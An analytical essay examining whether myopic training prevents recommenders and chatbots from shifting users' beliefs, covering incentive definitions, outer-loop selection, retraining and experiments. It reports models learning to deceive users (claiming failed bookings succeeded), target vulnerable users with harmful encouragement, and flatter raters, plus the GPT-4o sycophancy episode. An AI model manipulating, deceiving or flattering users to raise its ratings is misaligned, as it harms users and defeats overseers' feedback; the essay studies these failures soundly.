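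Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while under influence from many directions. That is plausible for someone who gets news from several independent sources, but less convincing for someone who gets most of it from one feed, or from several feeds that all rank by clicks and so push the same way. The puzzle box is also a better model of undirected effects than of systematic ones, because fumbling presses on different spots at random, whereas a feed with a systematic side effect pushes beliefs in the same direction every day.

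They are cautious about assuming stability. One bad example is enough to show that something is unstable, but they consider stability hard to prove and describe it as an empirical matter of degree. Nothing manipulable can be stable under all behaviour, because a harmful sequence of posts does the same damage whether or not it was chosen for its effect on the reader. In their recommender simulation, preferences drifted even after they had removed the incentive to change them. They add that a real feed could be unstable because the content that most interests a user, given their current world view, might radicalize them.

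They test a different method, but their condition also applies to myopia because both methods remove a gain from influencing people and leave the influence in place.

### An objection from correlated variables

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a related problem with Carey and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for what users would click on if their opinions had not changed. Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem with stability.

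Their example is a mobile game that picks opponents for new players to get them to spend money. It can match a new player with a stronger one who uses an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it. To stop this, the designer has the system predict purchases from the player's *original* ranking of the weapons and choose opponents based on those predictions.

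This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is no better but costs more. The new player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent uses, and only the player's ranking of the two depends on the opponent. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in either case, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

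If the flashy sword were an equally expensive mace instead, someone who lost to it would also start to learn how to use a mace, so skill and ranking would change together.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player picks up | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

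The designer's method needs a prediction for the last row, but the data contain only the first two. If the system has learned that purchases follow the ranking, it predicts a longsword and the method works. If it has learned that purchases follow skill, it predicts a mace and sends in the opponent with the mace, as it would have without the fix. Both models fit the data equally well. More data may not solve this problem, because players who learn the mace without coming to prefer it will be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' strength and buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then choose everyone's opponents based on that artist's behaviour.

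Armstrong and Gorman describe the problem as mutual information between the two variables, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here, knowing skill removes all uncertainty about the ranking, so a model that uses only skill can reintroduce the ranking.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the proposal, agreed that a system may influence a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive on it, especially if the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. He still defended the concept for its intended purpose, which was to identify instrumental goals. His group had added "instrumental" to the name for this reason, and the new name appears in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect because, with mutual information, a system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating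 the variable, and the fix then fails. Everitt conceded that there might be subtleties there.

Everitt is right about the definition. The matchmaker with the modified reward gains nothing by changing how players rank weapons, which is all the path test establishes. But Armstrong's point matters more to the player, who ends up with the mace either way. Armstrong's description also fits the pandas at 0.6, where the post-by-post policy behaves exactly like one that aims to create panda lovers. The two behave alike only while the correlation holds. If the first panda link falls out of fashion and its click chance drops to 0.45, the post-by-post policy returns to showing cats, while the five-post policy keeps showing pandas.

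Part of the objection does not apply to a myopic system, because it learns from real clicks and never has to predict what a user with their old opinions would have done. The correlation between what gets a click and what changes the user still affects a myopic system.

Mutual information alone does not measure how much harm that correlation does. Among readers who see a first panda link, the click determines whether the reader will become fond of pandas. The mutual information between the two is about 0.97 bits at a click chance of either 0.6 or 0.4, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. Yet the post-by-post policy changes 60% of readers at 0.6 and none at 0.4, because it shows the panda link only when readers are more likely to click it than the cat link.

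### Conflicting definitions of an incentive to influence

Researchers use the word "incentive" both for what a system gains from and for what it predictably does, which causes confusion here. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say there is an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes the user relative to inaction. The pandas at 0.6 under post-by-post training therefore count as an influence incentive, even though there is no instrumental control incentive. In the table below, showing only cats and leaving Bob alone stand in for inaction.

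| Case | Instrumental control incentive on later preferences | Influence incentive, or impact incentive relative to inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas at 0.4, one post counts | No | No |
| Pandas at 0.6, one post counts | No | Yes |
| Pandas at 0.4, five posts count | Yes | Yes |
| Bob, two steps count | Yes | No |

In the last row, the best two-step plan for Bob relies on his views but leaves them unchanged, so the instrumental notion is not simply the narrower one. Influence and impact incentives also differ from each other, though less. A policy that changes one user in a million has an influence incentive if all optimal policies do the same, but a sensible threshold for impact incentives would exclude so small an effect.

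The difference in usage can make researchers appear to contradict each other. Carroll and colleagues write that shortening the horizon can make other influence incentives emerge. This is possible in their sense because a shorter horizon can make a different action optimal, and that action may change the user where the old one did not. An example is showing clickbait that gets a click today but makes the user like the site less tomorrow. In the instrumental sense, a shorter horizon cannot create an incentive to change preferences that form after the episode, because it only removes rewards and cannot create a new way to reach one.

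Krueger and colleagues define incentives by behaviour. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. Over five posts, there is an incentive to make readers fond of pandas whether the first click chance is 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.4 the post-by-post learner shows cats, so the incentive is hidden from it. At 0.6 it learns to show pandas, so by this definition the incentive is revealed, even though training never rewarded it for later clicks. Behaviour can therefore distinguish the two kinds of shift only where the immediate reward favours leaving the user's preferences unchanged.

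Farquhar and colleagues use the term "incentivized side-effects" for cases like the radicalizing content, which they leave to future work. From here on, a shift is *incentivized* only if the policy gains credited reward through it. Under this definition, their radicalizing feed and the post-by-post pandas at 0.6 both cause *incidental* shifts, which are also systematic. "Impact incentive" keeps Carey's meaning, and "influence incentive" refers only to the definition by Carroll and colleagues.

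## Shifts that pay off before the episode ends

The second premise of the argument for myopia is that when the system changes a user's preferences, the change affects reward only after that episode ends. This is usually true when the episode is a single click, because readers decide whether to click a link before they read the linked page. It is false when an episode is long enough for the user's preferences to change and then affect reward. The shift is then a means to credited reward, so per-episode training incentivizes it.

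### One decision is enough

Everitt and colleagues analyse a recommender that makes only one decision. Even with this shortest possible horizon, its posts earn clicks partly by changing the user's opinions, so those changes still affect its reward.

Suppose a news app fills a page with ten posts at once. A page of local news gets 3 clicks on average. Another page opens with a post that makes readers angry, followed by posts that mainly angry people click. That page gets 4 clicks on average, but it would get only 1 if its readers stayed calm. The app therefore gains by making people angry, even if training ignores everything that happens after they leave the page.

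Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have given conflicting advice about myopia. Some recommend it to avoid incentives to influence people, while others, including Everitt and colleagues, give examples where a one-step horizon produces such incentives. The two positions are compatible because one step can be a single link or a whole page, and a preference change and its payoff can both occur within a whole page.

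The same thing happens on the site with cat and panda posts if it picks all five posts together and training credits that choice with all five possible clicks. The sequence is now one episode, and at a first-click chance of 0.4 the best policy for that episode shows pandas. If readers saw the panda posts but kept their old tastes, those posts would earn only

0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

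clicks, fewer than the 0.97 from cats. The policy picks pandas only because they change the reader. At a first-click chance of 0.6, by contrast, pandas would have beaten cats even without the change.

In a longer episode, the site can make up for a larger loss of clicks at the start. With n posts, cats yield 1 − 0.5ⁿ clicks and pandas yield np, where p is the chance of a click on the first panda link. Pandas yield more when p is above (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

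| Posts in the episode | Pandas win if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.03 |

With thirty posts and p = 0.04, the best policy drives away 96% of readers at the first link to get thirty clicks from each of the remaining 4%.

### Where the boundary falls

A companion app is a chatbot that people talk to as a friend over weeks or months. Suppose that on the third evening, its replies lead a user to stop calling friends and talk to the app instead. If the episode is one reply and the reward is a rating of that reply, this withdrawal doesn't increase the reward, because it comes after the rating. If the episode is the evening's session, the withdrawal increases the reward only if it makes the user stay longer or give better ratings that evening. If the episode is a 30-day month and the reward is the number of days on which the user opens the app, the withdrawal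 can increase the reward on each of the remaining 27 days. The shift is therefore incidental in the first case and may be incentivized in the last, even though the user and the replies are the same.

Whether a shift is worthwhile also depends on how late in the episode it happens. In the conspiracy example, converting Bob is worthwhile only if at least two more steps follow. If training splits the relationship into fixed 30-day episodes with one video a day, converting him is worthwhile only up to day 28. If training instead credits each video with the reward from that day and the next 29, converting him is worthwhile on any day.

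A reward signal can also cover events after the point where a company says an episode ends. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reinforcement learning used a fixed conversation history and optimized only the next reply. But one signal that the team learned to predict, and used to select training examples, was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. A reply can raise that signal by making the user curious or worried. Where an episode ends therefore depends on when the company measures the reward as well as how many replies it optimizes at a time.

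### Ratings come after the change

People rate a reply after reading it, whereas they click on content before seeing it. A reply that flatters them or convinces them of something false has therefore already changed them when they rate it. The path a₀ → θ₁ → r₀, from the reply through the user's new state to the rating, fits inside a single-reply episode.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme version, the final-reward objective, in which the user as they are at the end judges the whole interaction. The system maximizes the expected value of

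R_{θ_H}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_{θ_H}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H),

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive situations, a₀, a₁ and so on are the system's actions, and R_{θ_H} is the evaluation by someone in the cognitive state θ_H that the user has reached after H steps. If Bob rates the first conspiracy video only after it has converted him, he gives it 100 instead of −100, against 10 for being left alone. The optimal policy then converts him even at a horizon of one.

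Carroll and colleagues liken standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to this objective, because raters compare replies in retrospect. They warn that training may teach a chatbot to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. In the same table, they list this kind of training as an example of a myopic objective. Both descriptions fit, since the reply is the whole episode and the rating comes at its end. The reward depends on raters' reactions, but users later encounter whatever tactics worked on the raters.

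Some developers make the user's final state the explicit target. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot in conversations of up to ten turns with simulated users. The simulator updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole dialogue. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2.

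Improving someone's mood is a reasonable aim for a supportive chatbot, but a reward based on final mood can favor a conversation in which the user felt worse most of the time. If one simulated user's mood stays at 60 throughout and another's stays at 20 until it jumps to 80 after the last reply, the first conversation earns 0.6 and the second earns 0.8. The reward is also the same for two users who end up feeling equally good, even if one feels better after understanding a problem and the other after hearing that someone else is to blame.

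Feedback from real users is noisier than a simulator's score. Nie and colleagues report that it stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so their main reward came from a model trained on annotators' preferences. In the end they used predicted thumbs-up reactions only to select training examples, and they say how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

### Training on users' own ratings

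*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of what happens when developers use such feedback directly. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. The conversations covered 28 scenarios of four kinds, and the model had one or two turns in each conversation. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the top sixteenth by rating and away from the bottom sixteenth.

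| Scenario | What the model learned | Main route to a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | To encourage drinking, theft or violence | The user already wanted approval |
| Political questions | To agree with even the most extreme views | The user already held the view |
| Booking help | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or to talk the user out of booking | The user believed the claim or dropped the plan |
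| Advice on a risky act | To leave out the dangers | The user did it, enjoyed it and rated later replies higher |

Only booking help and risky advice clearly involve an incentivized shift, because in those cases the model raises its rating by changing what the user believes or decides. In therapy talk and political questions, the model mostly exploits what users already want. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in values, though they grant that the same mathematics could describe both.

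The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy talk, the model learned them even when only 2% of users rewarded them. It learned to recognize those users from background notes, such as a remark that someone trusts the chatbot too readily, and gave everyone else normal advice. In a variant where the two groups differed only in favourite colour, it learned to tell them apart by colour. In another variant, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of the rest.

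Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but in booking help it replaced lying with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking. The model learned to mislead people even when the horizon was only one or two replies. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten replies and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

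These experiments show that training will reinforce influencing the user when doing so raises reward within the episode, but not how often real users present that opportunity. Williams and colleagues concede that the risky-advice scenarios are unrealistic, since harmful acts there reliably lead to better ratings later in the same conversation.

Later work found that the precise targeting depends on what the model can tell about its users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reused the RLVER simulator, in which 24.6% of users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained models with this share set at levels from 0% to 50%, then tested them on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

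Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it had lowered its threshold for siding with anyone, including people who wanted candour. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

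When each user's goal was stated in words during training, most of the targeting returned. The model then sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. So if a model can't identify which users reward flattery, a minority's reactions can change how it treats everyone.

Both teams found that standard benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, largely missed what their models had learned. Neither team measured whether real people changed their minds after reading such replies.

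### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

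OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users on the new version with the rest, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same kind of feedback that training had just started to reward.

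In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted in a post on its community forum (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI was describing what the feedback left out, but the feedback could also have rewarded influence directly, since users give a thumbs-up after reading a reply, when they may already feel vindicated by it. OpenAI's accounts don't include measurements of what users believed before and after, so we can't tell how much of the approval came from changing users and how much came from agreeing with them.

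### When the change outlasts the episode

A belief that a chatbot changes for the sake of a rating doesn't have to disappear once the user has given the rating. Suppose someone asks whether to try smoking. The chatbot plays down the risks, and the person tries a cigarette, enjoys it and rates the next reply higher. A year later they smoke twenty a day. Write θ₁ for their attitude to smoking during the conversation and θ₂ for their attitude a year later:

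reply → θ₁ → rating, and θ₁ → θ₂.

The rating would have been lower if θ₁ had not changed, so there is an instrumental control incentive on θ₁. There is none on θ₂, because changing θ₂ alone would not affect any counted rating. The shift is incentivized within the episode, and its later effects are incidental. Williams and colleagues list this timing among the reasons feedback goes wrong, because users may rate a reply before its harm becomes apparent.

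Training reinforces two replies equally if they earn the same rating, even if the attitude created by one fades by evening and the attitude created by the other lasts for decades. But what earned the rating determines the direction of the lasting change. That change can also be good. A pupil may rate a tutoring program's lesson highly because fractions finally make sense, and that understanding will remain useful long after the program is rewarded.

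Political beliefs may be stable, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, but that is less reassuring in this mixed case because stability protects only against influence that isn't aimed at them. During the conversation, the chatbot's replies are aimed at the belief, because training has selected replies that earn higher ratings by changing it. A person whose views would survive years of incidental influence from a news feed may still lose them in an hour of such replies, and nothing in the training rewards the chatbot for restoring them afterwards.

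## Selection and retraining across episodes

Premise 3 of the argument for myopia holds that only per-episode training selects the policy. In practice, companies often train several versions of a feed or chatbot, test them on users for days or weeks, release one and later retrain it on what users did. An *outer loop* is a process that selects, tunes or retrains policies using results from many episodes, and the inner loop is the training inside it. An outer loop can favour a version because that version changed its users, even if the inner loop never credited any action with that change.

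### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own behaviour. If a collision alarm makes drivers brake, its later data will contain fewer collisions, which is a welcome auto-induced shift. Snowy roads in winter also change the input data of a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

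A recommender also causes such a shift if it drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to do this may be *present* but *hidden* from a myopic learner, yet *revealed* to an outer loop that compares accuracy after a month. Even then, the system may not *pursue* it, perhaps because it can't identify which articles drive readers away.

A recommender may therefore leave its users' preferences unchanged either because the incentive to change them isn't revealed to it or because it is too weak to act on that incentive. To distinguish these cases, Krueger and colleagues designed two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner passes if it behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

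In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average 0. Training minimizes the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for A, B will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of having variance σ². Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes σ² one step later, so it lowers the total error over many steps if σ² is above 0.25. A learner that minimizes each step's error separately should still predict 0.

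The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1, so cooperating gives a higher discounted return only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0. A learner that follows this objective always defects and earns −1/2 per step, although always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation counts as failing the test. Like showing Bob the first conspiracy video, it gives up reward now to create a situation that earns more later.

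Plain learners, trained without an outer loop, almost always passed both tests.

### Selection among myopic learners

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains for an interval of T steps.
2. The outer loop ranks the learners by their performance on the last step of the interval.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
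4. It randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate.

The copies include the learned policy as well as the settings. The reward was unchanged and γ was still 0, but learners in large populations now often failed both tests.

In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates with probability c earns c/2 − 1/2 per step on average. One that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% averages −0.45. The inner loop pushes both towards defecting because it treats the previous move as fixed. The outer loop compares learners by rewards that depend on their own previous moves, so it tends to keep the cooperators. Failures were more common with short intervals, which let the outer loop select more often, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

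Learners sometimes failed even at T = 1, when the outer loop compares them on only one step's reward. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original earns −1/2. By the payoff table, both defectors earn −1/2 one step later, while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts turning the defectors back into cooperators. This works without a long horizon because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its current reward already includes the benefit.

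Two control experiments separated these mechanisms. The first used an outer loop that maximized the summed reward of the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only for T above 1, so a longer horizon can be enough to produce it. The second removed the outer loop to test the correlation between successive moves.

### A myopic learner that cooperates anyway

The learner in this control experiment used Q-learning with γ = 0. It kept an average reward for each action and chose the action with the higher average, except that 10% of the time it chose at random. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

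If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection follows defection, which earns −1/2. In the failed runs, the average rewards for the two moves stayed close together, at around −0.07. The learner was crediting each move with a reward that depended partly on the move before it.

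This failure occurred in only 10 of 30 runs, including the first five, and it required the researchers to give the learner a false memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and start it as if it had just cooperated. Cooperation could then persist for 50,000 steps, but without this setup the learner always learned to defect.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a similar cycle between two Q-learners. While both cooperate, occasional experiments make defecting look more rewarding, so one learner switches and the other soon follows. Once both defect, rewards drop and the estimated reward for defecting falls. The estimate for cooperating stays high because the learners now rarely try it, so both return to cooperating. The cycle disappears if the learners update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza use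 the cycle to explain how pricing algorithms can settle on high prices without anyone intending them to collude.

A recommender could make the same mistake. Suppose the cat-and-panda site has been showing only pandas, and it records one click rate per type of post, ignoring what each reader has read before. Each reader has a 40% chance of clicking the first panda link. Of 100 readers, 40 click it, become fond of pandas and click all four remaining links, which gives 200 clicks on 260 links, or 77%. Cats get 50%, so the site keeps showing pandas. If it had started with cats and tried a panda only occasionally, the panda rate would have stayed near 40% and the site would have kept showing cats.

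A model that took each reader's history as input could learn that new readers click panda links only 40% of the time, and would show them cats. Without that input, the site fails even though all three premises of the argument for myopia hold. The argument is about what an optimal policy would gain, but a learner may not find that policy if it confuses the effect of an action with the effect of the state in which it usually takes that action.

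### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, which later experiments reused. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Two quantities then change:

- The loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article, which affects how often such users return.
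- Their interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales their interests.

The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, whose outer loop selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Some of this would happen under any recommender, because in the simulation every top article increases interest in its topic. The effect of selection is therefore the difference between the results of training with and without it.

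Better recommenders might change users more simply because they are better, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the selected recommenders changed users less than the ordinary ones. Above 60%, they changed users more. The researchers interpret this as evidence that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. Comparing at equal accuracy does not fully separate the two effects, because changing users can itself raise accuracy. The pattern also held only when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

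### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to hide the incentive from the outer loop again. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. When a learner cooperates in the dilemma, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Its own reward depends on what another learner did, so it ranks higher by defecting. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop selects.

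Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners, although ten learners with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also made the Q-learner pass every time.

On the simulated news site, swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training, and it made learning harder for ordinary recommenders. The proposed explanation is that the copies of the site develop different user populations. Once one copy has mostly sports fans and another mostly politics fans, a recommender adapted to one does badly in the other. A company that rotated groups of users among versions of its feed could have the same problem.

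### Tests that compare returning users

Companies rarely run population-based training on their users, but they do run A/B tests. Suppose the cat-and-panda site trains post by post and so shows cats. An engineer tries a version that shows pandas, and the company compares total clicks per visitor. The panda version gets more clicks only because it changes readers' tastes, so when the company switches to it, the A/B test has rewarded the shift. In the path test, the decision is now the choice of version, and a path leads from it through readers' tastes to the score. A shift can therefore be incidental for the inner loop, the post-by-post training, and incentivized for the outer loop, the A/B test.

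OpenAI's GPT-4o update went through an outer loop of this kind. Training rated individual responses, but the A/B test also measured usage patterns, according to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company by then. Engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, one version stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released that version.

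A test that favours daily return rewards any change in users that brings them back, such as growing attached to the chatbot. It equally rewards a chatbot for being useful, and a spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI watches return rates for that reason. The published figures don't show how much attachment and usefulness each contributed to return rates.

This selection is also much weaker than in the experiments. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each chosen from a limited number of candidates. Krueger and colleagues saw frequent failures only with large populations and short intervals. But the outer loop in their experiments changed training settings at random, while engineers can study why users returned to one version and use what they learn to build the next, so they may need far fewer rounds.

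### Retraining on changed users

A feed that retrains every week learns from users whom last week's feed has already influenced. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses this process mathematically. Let D(m) be the population that results from using model m. Retraining fits a new model to the data from D(m), puts it to use and repeats. If the process settles, it does so at a *stable* model, the one with the lowest error on the population that it has itself produced. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the population that it would produce:

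stable: m\* = argmin over m of error(m on D(m\*))

optimal: m° = argmin over m of error(m on D(m))

In the first line, the population stays fixed while the models compete, so no model gains by changing people's preferences. This kind of retraining adapts the model to a preference shift without rewarding it for causing the shift. In the second line, a model can win the comparison by changing people's preferences.

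A feed that only follows users' preferences can still change them a lot. Suppose a user wants politics 20% of the time when the feed shows none, and with probability 0.2 + 0.5x when politics makes up a share x of the feed. Each retraining sets x to the latest probability. Starting from 0.2, x goes to 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and eventually 0.4, so the user's interest in politics doubles. If the coefficient on x were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the feed would end up showing only politics.

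If the feed in this example used x as its prediction and training scored it by squared error, a model that took its own influence into account would show no politics. The average error would be 0.24 at x = 0.4 but 0.20 at x = 0, because someone who wants politics only a fifth of the time is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this optimum because each round evaluates all models on the same users. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds a regularization term so that retraining settles at the optimum, which would make retraining reward preference shifts instead of just following them.

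The proof that retraining settles requires people to respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends it to populations whose response also depends on their current state. This fits users whose tastes carry over from month to month. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go wrong if the outcome is known only for cases that the model accepted. Similarly, a feed gets no clicks on posts it never shows, so it may miss a user's new interest.

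A field experiment shows how much a feed may learn from a small change in its data. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. For about a week, the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep, making them more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one such video had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

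Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The feed also showed more games, anime and sports and less news. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw often. Time spent on live streams, which the feed didn't select, stayed the same. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed an interest in celebrity content that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender served that interest after retraining.

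On this reading, the loop only followed what users did, since nobody had selected the campaign for raising use. Users' preferences may not even have shifted, because the interest could have been there all along. The researchers didn't measure preferences or well-being. They did find that users became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, which could mean better matching or a change in the users, and they can't fully exclude a change in the users. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because if it came entirely from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use must have risen by about 93% after one boosted video, generally under thirty seconds long.

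Luo and colleagues add that the platform trains on data from all users together, so the control group's feed may also have changed. This would make their estimates too low and undermine context swapping, which assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect each other.

### When retraining lengthens the horizon

Retraining can reward a preference shift if the company predicts a longer-term metric. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show this in an appendix on why it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. They consider a recommender that predicts a metric such as session watch time for each candidate video, shows the video with the highest prediction, and retrains on the results. Although the recommender makes one choice at a time without planning, each retraining estimates how well the current policy does after each choice, and each new deployment switches to the choices that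 did best. This is policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that, with accurate enough estimates, converges to the best policy for the long-term metric.

For example, suppose the cat-and-panda site predicts total clicks over the rest of the visit, can identify which readers already like pandas, and starts by showing cats with an occasional random panda. The chance of a click on the first link is again 0.5 for cats and 0.4 for pandas.

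| | Predicted clicks if the first post is a cat | Predicted clicks if it is a panda | What the site then shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 0.97 | 0.4 × (1 + 0.94) ≈ 0.78 | Cats to new readers, pandas to panda fans |
| Second retraining | 0.97 | 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2.0 | Pandas to new readers too |

At the first retraining, creating a panda fan appears to gain no clicks, because the old policy went on to show such readers cats. Once the site shows pandas to its existing fans, each new fan is worth four more clicks in the data, and the next version creates fans to get those clicks.

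Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system may be the longest horizon among its metrics. If the metric is session watch time, retraining can therefore reward changes in a user that increase watch time within the session, but not those that increase it only the following week. They caution that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real feeds also filter and reorder what the model picks. Nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice.

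### Competition between companies

Companies also select policies by watching whether users stay or leave for a competitor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users had complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI began letting customers choose a friendlier personality. That decision followed users' existing preferences, some of which earlier versions of ChatGPT may have helped form.

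Competition also rewards creating such preferences when the company that creates them gets the benefit. If a chatbot makes someone attached to itself, its maker keeps the customer. If it gives them a general taste for flattery, they may move to a competitor that flatters more. The benefit then goes to the competitor, much as context swapping passes the benefit of cooperation to the next learner. Features that make it hard to leave, such as memory of past conversations, keep more of the benefit with the company that caused the change.

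## Experiments that separate the two kinds of shift

A platform's logs can show that users have changed, but not whether the system gained from changing them. On the panda site, when the chance of a first click is 0.6, the five-post and post-by-post policies show identical pages, although only the five-post policy gains from the change in readers. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change what earns reward and see whether the system behaves differently.

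### Removing the path to reward

The basic test compares a system trained as usual with one that differs only in that changed preferences no longer affect its reward. Any shift that disappears in the second system depended on the incentive, and any shift that remains is incidental.

Suppose the panda site picks all five posts at once to maximize total clicks. The path-removed version scores each sequence by the clicks it would get if readers kept the tastes they would have had after seeing cat posts.

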